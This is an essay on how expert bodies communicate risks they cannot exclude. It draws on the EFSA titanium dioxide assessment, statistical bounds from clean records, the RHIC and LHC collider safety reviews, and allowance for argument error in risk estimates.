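# How expert bodies should communicate possibilities they cannot rule out

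## What "we cannot rule it out" does and does not say

Governments and international organisations appoint groups of specialists, called expert bodies, to assess evidence for decision-makers. These bodies often have to report on a harm that the evidence neither establishes nor excludes, and many then use the stock phrase that the harm "cannot be ruled out".

In May 2021 a panel at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food risks for the European Union, published an assessment of titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in chewing gum, sauces and cake icing under the code E171. *Safety assessment of titanium dioxide (E171) as a food additive* (Younes, Aquilina and colleagues, 2021) stated that "a concern for genotoxicity could not be ruled out". Genotoxicity is the capacity to damage DNA, which may lead to cancer. The panel concluded that it could no longer consider E171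 safe, and the EU banned the additive from August 2022.

### Four readings of one sentence

On the weakest reading, the panel meant only that there is no contradiction in supposing that the pigment E171 damages DNA. The same is true of flour, so a reader who takes the sentence this way learns nothing from it.

The panel used "could not be ruled out" to mean that it could not show any dose to be safe. Toxicologists usually look for a dose that does animals no harm, divide it by a safety factor and publish the result as an acceptable daily intake. This method works only if there is a threshold below which the substance is harmless, and a substance that damages DNA may not have one. The panel judged that titanium dioxide particles can break DNA strands and damage chromosomes, though not cause gene mutations. It could not tell whether a threshold existed, and it found no particle size at which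 the concern stopped, so it set no acceptable daily intake.

A reader could also take the sentence to mean that experts think the harm very unlikely, and some experts who shared the panel's doubts did think so. Two British committees reviewed the pigment and reported in October 2024. The Committee on Mutagenicity's *Statement on the COM assessment of in vitro and in vivo genotoxicity* (2024) found "little evidence" of a health concern, but added that a definitive assessment was difficult without better studies, a view compatible with the European sentence. The Committee on Toxicity's *Statement on the safety of Titanium Dioxide (E171) as a Food Additive* (2024) still called a risk to health from British diets "unlikely". The Committee on Toxicity and the European panel both had the same animal study, which showed no reproductive or developmental harm at the highest dose tested, 1,000 milligrams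 per kilogram of body weight a day. The committee divided that dose by 100 to set a guidance value of 10 milligrams per kilogram a day. The European panel accepted the result but set no limit, because a study of fertility and development does not settle whether DNA damage has a threshold.

Finally, a reader may take the phrase to mean that harm is a serious prospect. The day after the panel published, the trade site NutraIngredients, in *EFSA rules additive as 'not safe' for use in food supplements* (2021), said the additive had been "deemed unsafe by European authorities due to genotoxic links". The article did not mention until its second paragraph that the scientists had reached no firm conclusion.

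The wording also doesn't show whether the test has changed. An earlier EFSA panel found in 2016 that E171 raised no concern about genotoxicity, and EFSA stood by that in 2018 and 2019, according to the timeline in *Safety of titanium dioxide (E171) as a food additive for humans*. By 2021 new studies had appeared, but EFSA was also applying its 2018 guidance on nanotechnology to a food additive for the first time, which brought studies of pure nanoparticles into the assessment. A reader comparing the 2016 and 2021 verdicts cannot tell how much of the change came from new evidence and how much from a stricter test.

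### No evidence of harm, and evidence of no harm

Observation almost never proves that something cannot happen, because a claim of impossibility also covers cases nobody has seen, including all future ones. If a thousand people eat a pigment without harm, that result is almost as likely with a risk of one in a million as with a risk of zero. The exception is a complete count. If every household in a town truthfully reports no burglary last year, there was none. Otherwise, calling an event impossible relies on a theory. Physicists can dismiss perpetual motion machines without testing each one because energy is conserved.

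*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, by the statisticians Altman and Bland (1995), is the classic warning about a related mistake, in which researchers find no statistically significant difference in a trial and report that there is none. One of its examples is a comparison of two treatments for bleeding veins, octreotide and sclerotherapy. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but recruited 100. With that number they had a 5% chance of a significant result even if the difference they were looking for was real. That is about the chance of a false positive when no difference exists, so a non-significant result was very likely either way. They declared the treatments equally effective, although their data were compatible with a gap of 20 percentage points in cure rates.

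The same error can hide a benefit. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack found a statistically significant effect, but the pooled results showed a 22% fall in deaths. Altman and Bland blame the "negative" trials for a long delay in recognising the benefit.

When a body reports "no evidence of harm", readers need to know whether anyone looked for harm and whether their studies could have detected it. In the British review of titanium dioxide, for example, the Committee on Mutagenicity found only two animal studies of the highest quality. Both were negative, but only one used a pigment close to the one in food. Of nine weaker studies, four were positive and five negative. "Little evidence" here describes a small set of studies that is somewhat reassuring, but much less so than a large set of negative results would be.

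Researchers can produce evidence of no harm, in a qualified sense. As Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, a conventional significance test cannot supply it, because such a test can only count against the hypothesis of no effect. But researchers can name in advance the smallest effect that would matter and then show that the data exclude anything that large. They can also calculate a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit "there is an effect" and "there is none". *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* (2026) treats a factor near 1 as absence of evidence and a factor below one third as evidence of absence. The first method can exclude an effect of a stated size and the second can make an effect less credible by a stated amount, but neither can show that an effect is impossible.

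### What a clean record is worth

For harms that either happen or do not, there is a simple way to put a number on what a clean record excludes. Suppose an event has the same unknown probability p on each of n independent trials. The chance of getting through all n without it is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes, so one can ask how large p could be before the record would be a surprise. With "surprise" fixed at a 5% chance:

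(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 trials this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised the shortcut in 1983 as the "rule of three". The result is an upper bound, the highest probability still compatible with the evidence at a stated confidence level, here 95%.

After 100 clean trials, the exact bound is 2.95%, or about 1 in 34, and the shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of trials gives 3%. After 10,000, the bound is 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300. If people then repeat the activity a million times a year, the record is still compatible with 300 accidents annually. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean trials. A body that wants 99% confidence instead of 95% must replace the 3 with 4.6, and its exact bound after 100 trials rises to 4.5%.

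Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, collected published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bound on the risk of such an injury still ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

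Calling the bound the "maximum risk" is a little loose, since the true risk can exceed it. The more common mistake is to treat it as an estimate of the risk. Winkler, Smith and Fryback examined this mistake in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002). In their example, an established contrast agent for X-rays causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors give a new agent to 167 patients and see no reaction. The rule of three puts the bound at 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent, even though the doctors have seen nothing to suggest that the new one is more dangerous.

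Winkler and colleagues start instead from what doctors already know. They assume that the new agent is probably about as risky as the old one, and give that assumption the weight of 28 patients with 0.042 reactions among them. Adding the 167 patients who had no reaction gives 0.042 reactions in 195 patients, a best estimate of 0.022%, which is about one-eightieth of the bound. With so few data, the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. Even among starting assumptions that statisticians designed to express ignorance, the 95% limit ranged from nearly zero to 1.8%.

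Caution can also backfire. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Someone who wanted to be careful might use the upper bound on the false-positive rate, 3 in 13,000, which gives the baby a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. The best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, gives a 5.3% chance, so the cautious choice makes the disorder look about a third as likely.

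All of this assumes that the trials resemble the case people are worried about. A clean record from expert surgeons is a poor guide to how beginners will do, and 10,000 runs of a machine at low power may be weak evidence about its safety at higher power. The trials may also not be independent. A hundred operations by one surgeon with one set of instruments provide less information than a hundred by different teams. No formula corrects for these problems, so somebody has to judge how alike the cases are.

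For some harms there are no trials at all. As n approaches zero, the upper bound from the exact formula rises to 100%, so the record alone is compatible with any probability. A body that wants to say more has to draw on theory, analogy or expert judgement, as physicists did when they reviewed whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth.

### Who writes the sentence, and for whom

Most expert bodies do not make the decisions they advise on. In its public notice on titanium dioxide, EFSA explained that it was not banning the substance, because that was a matter for the European Commission and the member states. EFSA's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) likewise makes assessors responsible for analysing uncertainty and decision-makers responsible for settling what it means for the decision.

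That guidance also requires a conclusion to be well defined, so that someone could in principle find out whether it was true, and recommends expressing uncertainty as a probability. "A concern could not be ruled out" is poorly defined in this sense. An experiment might show whether the pigment damages DNA in people who eat it, but no experiment could show whether a concern about it could be ruled out in 2021. Diane Benford and Maged Younes are named on both documents, which suggests that the habit is hard to break even for people who know the rules, and it is an old habit. Contractors who reviewed 219 EFSA opinions from 2008 to early 2010 counted 1,199 expressions of uncertainty, of which 66 were numbers, according to *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (2018).

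European food law names consumers, food businesses and academics as audiences, as well as decision-makers. But EFSA produces plain-language material for only about a tenth of its 500 or more assessments a year (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019, *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*). For the rest, all readers have only the technical wording.

An expert body can mislead these readers with a false alarm, by warning of a harm that does not exist, or with false reassurance, by playing down one that does. Which of these happened with titanium dioxide is still in dispute. In November 2023 the food additives committee of the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization reaffirmed that the pigment needed no numerical limit, citing "the absence of any identifiable hazard" in the diet, according to the Center for Research on Ingredient Safety's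 *Titanium Dioxide Update 2023*. If that committee is right, Europe gave up a harmless pigment, but if the EFSA panel's worry was justified, people in Great Britain, where the additive was still legal in October 2024, have been eating something that damages DNA.

With a fixed body of evidence, a panel can lower the risk of a false alarm only by raising the risk of missing a real harm, and vice versa. Better studies reduce both risks, and the Committee on Mutagenicity asked for some on E171 itself. How much of one risk to accept to reduce the other depends on how burdensome the precaution is and how serious the harm would be. E171 is a pigment used only to make food look nicer, so a false alarm about it would do little damage, while one about a vaccine could do much more.

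"Cannot be ruled out" appeals to a panel caught between the two because the panel can defend the phrase whether or not the harm appears, having given a warning without saying the harm would happen. The risk of error passes to the reader, who has to guess which of the four readings the panel meant.

### Five views on what to say instead

People who have thought hard about this problem hold five main views on the remedy, each developed most fully in a particular field.

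- Say that the danger is excluded, if theory and observation together are strong enough. Physicists took this course over particle colliders.
- Give a probability, and let it include the chance that the analysis itself is mistaken. The test case is gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly.
- Use a fixed scale of words, each tied to a range of probabilities or a level of confidence, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does.
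- Describe the outcome and what it would do, without attaching a likelihood. Some sea-level scientists do this for very high rises that they cannot put odds on.
- State who must prove what before anyone acts, so that everyone knows in advance what happens if the evidence stays inconclusive.

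## Saying that the danger is excluded: the particle collider reviews

The case for plain reassurance starts from the fact that experts could truthfully say "we cannot rule it out" about almost any harm, including a particle collider destroying the Earth. The European food panel used nearly the same words about the pigment E171, for which it had evidence of DNA damage, so a reader who meets the phrase in both places will assume that the collider also worries the experts. A reader who is told "there is no danger" may believe that the probability is exactly zero when it is one in a billion billion billion, but that is a much smaller mistake.

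A panel needs two kinds of support before it can say that a danger is excluded. Well-tested theory must show that the harm will not happen, and observations that do not depend on that theory must support the same conclusion. Colliders are the classic case because natural collisions provide the observations. Cosmic rays, which are particles from space, have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, some of them with more energy than any machine can produce.

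### The RHIC review

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, smashed gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Before it started, the physicist Frank Wilczek said in print that the idea that it might set off a disaster was "not plausible", and a surge of press inquiries followed, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). Brookhaven's director asked Wilczek and three other physicists, Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe and Jack Sandweiss, to write a report. They finished it by the end of September 1999, and it examined three fears.

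- Strangelets are hypothetical lumps of matter rich in strange quarks, which are heavier than the quarks in ordinary nuclei. A stable lump with negative charge could swallow one nucleus after another until it had converted the planet.
- A microscopic black hole, if it did not vanish at once, might settle inside the Earth and slowly consume it.
- Empty space may not be in its lowest-energy state. In vacuum decay, a violent collision tips it into a lower one, and the change spreads at the speed of light.

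In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the revised version of that report, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues dismissed black holes in a few lines. Gravity in a RHIC collision is at least 10^22 times too weak to form one. They pointed out that total energy is the wrong measure of danger, since by that measure hitting a fastball would be more dangerous than any collider experiment. A black hole could form only if the energy were packed into a tiny space.

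For vacuum decay, the RHIC reviewers relied on Piet Hut and Martin Rees's 1983 estimate that about 10^47 comparable cosmic-ray collisions had already taken place in the part of the universe whose effects would have reached us by now. RHIC would add about 2 × 10^11 collisions, and dividing this by the earlier total gives an upper bound of 2 × 10^-36 on the chance that RHIC would trigger vacuum decay. Hut and Rees had counted collisions between iron nuclei, but RHIC would collide gold nuclei, which are much rarer in cosmic rays. Counting only nuclei about as heavy as gold weakens the bound to 2 × 10^-26.

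The panel found strangelets much harder to exclude. For one to be dangerous, four things would all have to be true: strange matter is stable in bulk, small lumps of it last long enough to matter, a collision can make one, and its preferred charge is negative. The panel thought each unlikely, especially that a collision could make one, because a strangelet is cold and a heavy-ion collision is extremely hot. They compared it to producing an ice cube in a furnace. They estimated from particle yields at lower energies that a negative strangelet as heavy as 20 protons would appear once in 10^46 collisions, so the chance of making one over RHIC's lifetime is about 2 × 10^-35.

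The observational evidence on strangelets was much weaker. The Moon has no atmosphere and plenty of iron in its soil. In five billion years, about 10^28 iron nuclei have struck iron nuclei there at the energies of an older Brookhaven accelerator, without turning the Moon into strange matter. But a strangelet made on the Moon would be moving fast and might break up before it came to rest. Depending on what one assumes about this, and about which nuclei and energies count as equivalent, the Moon's survival puts the upper bound on the risk from RHIC anywhere from 2 × 10^-11 to 1, and a bound of 1 excludes nothing. The physicists Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz argued that strangelets formed in open space would have ended up in stars and blown them up. They derived a bound of 2 × 10^-8 from the observed rate of stellar explosions, but it fails if strangelets decay before a star can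 form around them.

Jaffe and colleagues admitted that worst-case assumptions left "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on strangelets, but still called all three disasters "firmly excluded by compelling arguments based on well-established physical laws". For strangelets, the exclusion therefore depended on theory. They defended this by saying that no limit survives if people may assume arbitrarily bad physics. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found further ways the bounds could fail but agreed that this did not affect the theoretical arguments. Some other statements from the time were looser. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* quotes a claim that cosmic rays gave "ample reassurance" about RHIC, but the Moon's survival under cosmic rays does not justify a claim that strong.

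### Nature's own collisions

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, built the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring under the Franco-Swiss border, to collide protons with 7 teraelectronvolts (TeV) of energy each, where 1 TeV is a million million electronvolts (eV). An outside panel declared it safe in 2003. CERN then commissioned a new review from five physicists, four of them on its own theory staff. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) set out the cosmic-ray argument in its fullest form.

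The argument begins by comparing energies. When two LHC protons meet head on, all 14 TeV is available to make new particles. A cosmic-ray proton hits a proton in the air that is practically standing still, and most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. If the moving proton has energy E and the target has rest energy m, the energy available is

√(2Em)

A proton's rest energy is 0.94 × 10^9 eV. For a cosmic ray of 10^17 eV, the formula gives √(1.9 × 10^26), or about 1.4 × 10^13 eV (14 TeV). So a cosmic ray needs about 14,000 times the energy of an LHC proton to match the LHC's collision energy. Astronomers have observed cosmic rays of 10^20 eV, a thousand times more energetic than that.

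Cosmic rays of at least 10^17 eV hit each square centimetre of the Earth at a rate of 5 × 10^-14 per second, or about once every 600,000 years. The Earth's surface is 5 × 10^18 square centimetres, so about 250,000 arrive every second, and more than 3 × 10^22 have arrived over 4.5 billion years. About 10^17 collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two main detectors over the planned lifetime. Cosmic rays hitting the Earth have therefore produced the equivalent of the whole LHC programme about 100,000 times.

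By the rule of three from the medical examples, a clean record of 100,000 programmes is compatible with a risk of 3 in 100,000 for the next one, or about 1 in 33,000. Nobody would accept that risk of losing the planet. Ellis and colleagues therefore considered larger targets. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, which brings the count to a billion programmes. Our galaxy has about 10^11 stars of similar size, and the visible universe has about 10^11 similar galaxies. That makes 10^31 LHC programmes so far, with another 3 × 10^13 every second.

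Evidence from other stars also avoids a flaw in the Earth's own record. People can only count past collisions on a planet that has survived them, so they would see an intact Earth whether the risk was large or small. Astronomers could, however, see the destruction of a distant star. This check fails for vacuum decay, which would arrive at the speed of light without warning, so every living observer sees an intact universe. The enormous number of past collisions is therefore less decisive for vacuum decay than it looks, and the reassurance depends more on theory, which strongly suggests that vacuum decay would need far more concentrated energy than RHIC could provide.

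### Fast debris and slow debris

The cosmic-ray argument has a gap when applied to black holes. A black hole produced by a cosmic ray would move at nearly the speed of light and might pass through the Earth without slowing. In the LHC, the two protons' momenta largely cancel, so a few black holes might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. The Earth may therefore have survived natural collisions equivalent to 100,000 LHC programmes because any dangerous black holes flew straight through.

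In Einstein's theory, the Large Hadron Collider cannot make black holes at all. Some speculative theories add extra dimensions of space, which could make gravity strong enough at short distances for the collider to make them. But physicists expect any black hole to lose energy through Hawking radiation, and one this small should be gone in about 10^-27 seconds. No experiment has been sensitive enough to detect Hawking radiation directly. Ellis and colleagues give a separate argument from quantum mechanics that a black hole made from two quarks must be able to decay back into such particles.

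*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) examines what would follow if all of this were wrong. Electrically charged black holes are easy to deal with, because they lose energy in matter as other charged particles do. The Earth would stop those of up to about 7 TeV and the Sun would stop much heavier ones, so both would have collected many of them long ago. A neutral black hole interacts only through gravity, and might hit a single particle on its way through the Earth. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory that produces a black hole both neutral and stable, but they conceded that present knowledge "doesn't strictly rule out such a possibility".

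They also worked out how fast such an object would grow inside the Earth, always choosing the assumption that made it grow fastest. With eight or more dimensions of space-time, it would need about 100 billion years to do serious damage. With seven, it would need at least 6 billion, by which time the Sun will be near the end of its life. With six, it might need only tens of thousands of years, and with five the time would also be too short to be reassuring.

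For those cases they turned to white dwarfs, the burnt-out cores of stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast neutral black hole. Here they erred in the other direction and assumed the slowest plausible growth. The black hole would still destroy a white dwarf within thousands of years in some of the five-dimensional cases, and within 80 million in the seven-dimensional ones. Astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old. Both calculations depend on the distance below which gravity becomes unusually strong. If that distance is under about 200 ångströms (an ångström is roughly the width of an atom), the black hole grows too slowly to harm the Earth during the Sun's lifetime. If it is over about 15 ångströms, the old white dwarfs should not exist. These ranges overlap, so at least one of the arguments applies at any distance.

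A strong magnetic field reduces the energy of incoming cosmic rays, so Giddings and Mangano had to pick out heavy, old white dwarfs with weak fields. One of them has 1.17 times the mass of the Sun and is about 2.5 billion years old. Neutron stars are denser, but their fields are stronger, so they used neutron stars with a companion star. Cosmic rays strike the companion, and any neutral black holes made there fly into the neutron star regardless of its field. They offered this only as additional evidence, because it depends on how many of the highest-energy cosmic rays are protons.

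By 2008, measurements at RHIC had also strengthened the strangelet argument. They fitted a model that treats a collision as a furnace at 1.6 trillion degrees. Collisions of copper nuclei, which are close to iron in weight, behaved in the same way as collisions of gold, and this supported the comparison with the Moon. The LHC would be at least as hot and would have fewer protons and neutrons per unit of volume to build strangelets from. Ellis and colleagues concluded that it was less likely to make them than RHIC had been. They also proposed an initial test of the furnace model, for which the first thousand heavy-ion collisions would be enough.

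Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist, published two detailed objections to the black hole paper in August 2008. The first used a different model of black holes, by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, in which growth could be fast. The second was that Giddings and Mangano had assumed a minimum size better suited to data analysis than to disaster analysis, and that smaller black holes might pass through white dwarfs. Giddings and Mangano answered the first objection within 19 days but did not answer the second, according to *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), a law professor's study of the dispute. Casadio and Harms, with Sergio Fabi, later argued against any danger from the LHC, which greatly weakens Plaga's first objection. The second deserved a reply, although it concerns the third line of defence and matters only if the theory behind the first two has already failed.

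### From "no significant risk" to "proof"

Three documents presented this reasoning to the public in 2008, in increasingly strong terms. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Ellis and colleagues, including Mangano, wrote that microscopic black holes "present no conceivable danger". CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, which advises the laboratory's governing council, then called their work "proof" that excluded "any possibility" of danger from black holes. Johnson summarized the change as one from insignificant to inconceivable to impossible, although nobody had done a new calculation in between.

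Some of Johnson's criticisms go too far. He faults the committee for citing the Sun's survival, which he says Giddings and Mangano never relied on, but they did for charged black holes. He also writes that the 2008 review dropped the argument from Hawking radiation, but its abstract still gives that argument as the first reason black holes are harmless. His main complaint holds, because the calculations support a finding of "no significant risk" but don't exclude "any possibility" of danger.

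The difference doesn't matter to somebody deciding whether to worry. It matters more for the credibility of the next assurance, because the reasons behind these assurances kept changing. Jaffe and colleagues had called strong quantum gravity effects in accelerators "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future, but within a few years theorists were discussing black holes at the LHC. The 2003 panel then relied on black holes evaporating. The physicist William Unruh published doubts about Stephen Hawking's derivation of that effect, though he thought the effect itself almost certainly real. By 2008 the safety case relied mainly on the survival of white dwarfs. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes physicists abandoning old safety arguments and adopting new ones as theory changed. The conclusion stayed the same each time, and the later arguments relied more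 on observation, so this history can also be read as the safety case improving. The changes are still hard to reconcile with words like "proof", and critics have objected that the reviews made no allowance for errors in their own reasoning.

CERN physicists sometimes claimed more than their calculations supported. In August 2008 John Ellis, lead author of the review by the LSAG group, gave a talk at the laboratory meant "to provide the ammunition" for convincing outsiders. He called opponents "nuts" and said that the best answer was to get the machine working, saying, "Within a few weeks time, we will know that LSAG was right." A few weeks could not have shown that, because in the scenarios that had led Giddings and Mangano to turn to white dwarfs for evidence, a black hole would grow unnoticed inside the Earth for thousands of years. An electrical fault then damaged part of the ring before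 any collisions took place, and CERN lost more than a year to repairs.

### In court

Opponents sued in several places, and Johnson traces the cases up to late 2009. A Swiss court dismissed one case because treaties protect CERN from legal process there. In Germany, a plaintiff sued to make the government use its CERN membership to stop the machine from running at full power, lost, and appealed to the Federal Constitutional Court. The European Court of Human Rights rejected a request for emergency measures with a short email that gave no reasons.

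The lawsuit that came closest to addressing the science was in Hawaii, where Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho argued that the US government owed the public an environmental impact statement because it had helped to pay for the LHC. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the suit in 2008 because the US share in the project was too small to give her jurisdiction. But she wrote that "this extremely complex debate is of concern to more than just the physicists," and suggested settling it through politics.

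So none of these courts tested the experts' assurances. Johnson thinks a court could. He cites an American case from the 1940s in which a railway, fearing landslides, asked for an order to stop a coal company's mining, and equal numbers of experts testified on each side. The trial judge sided with the coal company, and the appeal court reversed him. With colliders, however, nearly everyone qualified to testify either has a career in the field or fears the machine. Brookhaven also had a reason to hurry in 1999, since a delay at RHIC could have helped its rival, CERN. Johnson proposes that judges who cannot follow the physics should instead ask how settled the underlying theory is, how carefully the scientists worked, and whether they were vulnerable to bias or likely to believe one another too easily.

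### The record since

Neither RHIC nor the LHC has harmed the planet. RHIC, which *The many lives of RHIC* (Dunlop and Fischer, 2026) describes as the first collider built for heavy ions, ran for about 25 years and has now shut down. In November 2026, Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Engineering the Teamwork Behind Big Science* (2026) listed the removal of STAR, one of RHIC's detectors, among the laboratory's engineering jobs. The LHC began colliding protons at the end of 2009.

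The fact that RHIC has run without disaster is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be here to record the failure if a strangelet had consumed the Earth, and a slowly growing black hole would not have been noticed yet. RHIC's measurements are better evidence, because they could have contradicted the furnace model and did not.

The clean record does not carry over to a more powerful machine either. To match a proposed 100 TeV collider, a cosmic ray would need about 5 × 10^18 eV by the same formula, some 50 times the LHC's equivalent. Such cosmic rays exist but are much rarer. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, therefore redid the analysis with new estimates of how many black holes the Earth would trap and what they would do to white dwarfs and neutron stars. They excluded the production of stable black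 holes with an electric charge, and used the same kinds of star to work out what constraints apply to the rest at the higher energy.

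## Giving a probability that allows for a mistaken analysis: gain-of-function research

The physicists who reviewed the colliders worked out bounds on the risk under a range of assumptions, but they never estimated the chance that their own reasoning was wrong. People who want probabilities from expert bodies regard this as a serious omission. They think a body that cannot exclude a harm must give its readers a probability, or at least an upper bound, that allows for argument error, meaning the chance that a bad theory, a bad model or a mistake in the calculation has spoiled the analysis. Readers can compare such a number with other risks and weigh it against the benefits of going ahead, which they cannot do with "cannot be ruled out" or "no danger".

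### The formula

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound, and arguments that look watertight sometimes aren't. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". If X happens, it happens either with a sound argument or with a flawed one, so adding the probabilities of these two cases gives

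P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. The report supplies only P(X|A).

Suppose the argument looks very solid, with a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw. Suppose also that catastrophe is unlikely even if the argument fails, again one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 10^-9 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 1.001 × 10^-6

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of the risk now comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. If its writers refined their calculation from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the total would hardly move.

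Argument error matters much less when the calculated risk is large. It might turn 10% into 10.001%. In principle it could also lower an estimate, but when the calculated risk is close to zero, almost any value of P(X|not A) will be higher and will raise the total.

The weak point of this calculation is P(X|not A), because there are usually no data on it. If P(X|not A) is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total falls to two in a billion and the correction is trivial. If it is one in ten, the total rises to one in 10,000. A panel that refuses to guess can still publish an upper bound, because P(X|not A) cannot exceed 1. The total therefore cannot exceed P(X|A) + P(not A), which in this example is about one in a thousand.

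Applied without judgement, that bound would forbid everything, since any safety argument might contain a mistake, even one about dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a way a dropped pencil could destroy the world, so disaster is just as likely if one holds on to it, and the two risks cancel. The reply is fair, but it means that somebody has to decide which fears have a plausible mechanism behind them before the formula is useful. They also apply the formula to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that their approach is misguided and the report's estimate of one in a billion is right, the 10% chance that their approach is sound raises the total to about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's estimate.

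### How often expert arguments fail

Ord and colleagues found no reliable statistics on mistakes in risk assessments, so they collected error rates from elsewhere. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research. A statistical model estimated that they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff got the dose wrong in 1 to 2% of drug administrations, even though such mistakes can kill patients. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly of rounding or transcription.

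These rates are only a loose guide to P(not A). A rounding error in a medical paper would rarely reverse a conclusion about whether an experiment is safe, and the rate of dosing mistakes on a hospital ward is weak evidence of how often physicists err when they have months to check their work. But journals retract only the worst papers, so retraction rates understate how often papers are wrong, and a long argument can go wrong in many places.

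Ord and colleagues divide the places where an argument can go wrong into theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was wrong when he estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. If a wrong theory or model does not affect the arithmetic, the chance that the whole argument is sound is P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C), where P(T) is the chance that the theory is adequate, P(M|T) is the chance that the model is adequate if the theory is,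 and P(C) is the chance that the calculation is correct.

Particle colliders provide the best evidence that a risk estimate should allow for a mistaken analysis. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz needed about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of a strangelet disaster at RHIC was below 2 × 10^-9 a year. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the whole argument has a 0.3% chance of a flaw, which is far larger than the estimated risk. The safety case did have a flaw, because it didn't account for the fact that people can observe only a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years.

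Their corrected bound, below 10^-12 a year, was smaller than the original. The conclusion therefore survived a flaw in the argument, which is a reason to think that P(X|not A) is often small. Ord and colleagues could have given this point more weight.

They judge CERN's Large Hadron Collider strictly. With 6.5 billion people alive, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths requires P(X|not A) × P(not A) to stay below 1.5 × 10^-7. If only one argument in 10,000 of this quality contains a serious error, then P(X|not A) must be below 0.15%, and they thought it "overly bold" to assume that without a substantive argument. Yet their worked example used 0.1%, which is under that limit. The example was an illustration, and they may have thought the collider a different case, but the paper's figures can support either verdict. They wanted further work on the missing terms, by a group that included more than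 theoretical physicists, but did not call for the collider to stay off permanently.

The paper's practical advice is easier to accept. It recommends that different teams repeat the calculations, that a "red team" try to show that the danger is real, and that analysts offer several independent arguments, as Giddings and Mangano did for black holes. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But independence is hard to achieve. Adrian Kent pointed out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the bounds on strangelets from astronomy relied on theoretical assumptions, so a mistake in the theory might undermine both the theoretical and the astronomical arguments.

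### Multiplying by six billion

In 2004, Kent complained mainly that physicists had called their bounds reassuring without considering how many people were at risk. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz had put an upper bound of 2 × 10^-8 on the risk over RHIC's planned ten years. Multiplied by the six billion people then alive, that allows 120 expected deaths. The weakest bound Kent took from the Brookhaven panel's study of the Moon, about 10^-5, allows 60,000.

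Kent stressed that these were only upper bounds and that the true risk might well be zero. His test was whether people would go ahead if they knew the risk was as high as the bound. If they would not, the case for safety has to rest partly on something other than the bound. He thought it clear that RHIC would never have won approval if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

The physicists had handled their own numbers badly. In the first version of its report, the Brookhaven panel said that even a bound of 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", a remark it withdrew after Kent objected. Dar and his colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, or 50 million ten-year runs. But their bound of 2 × 10^-8 per run allows up to a 63% chance that the Earth would be destroyed in that time.

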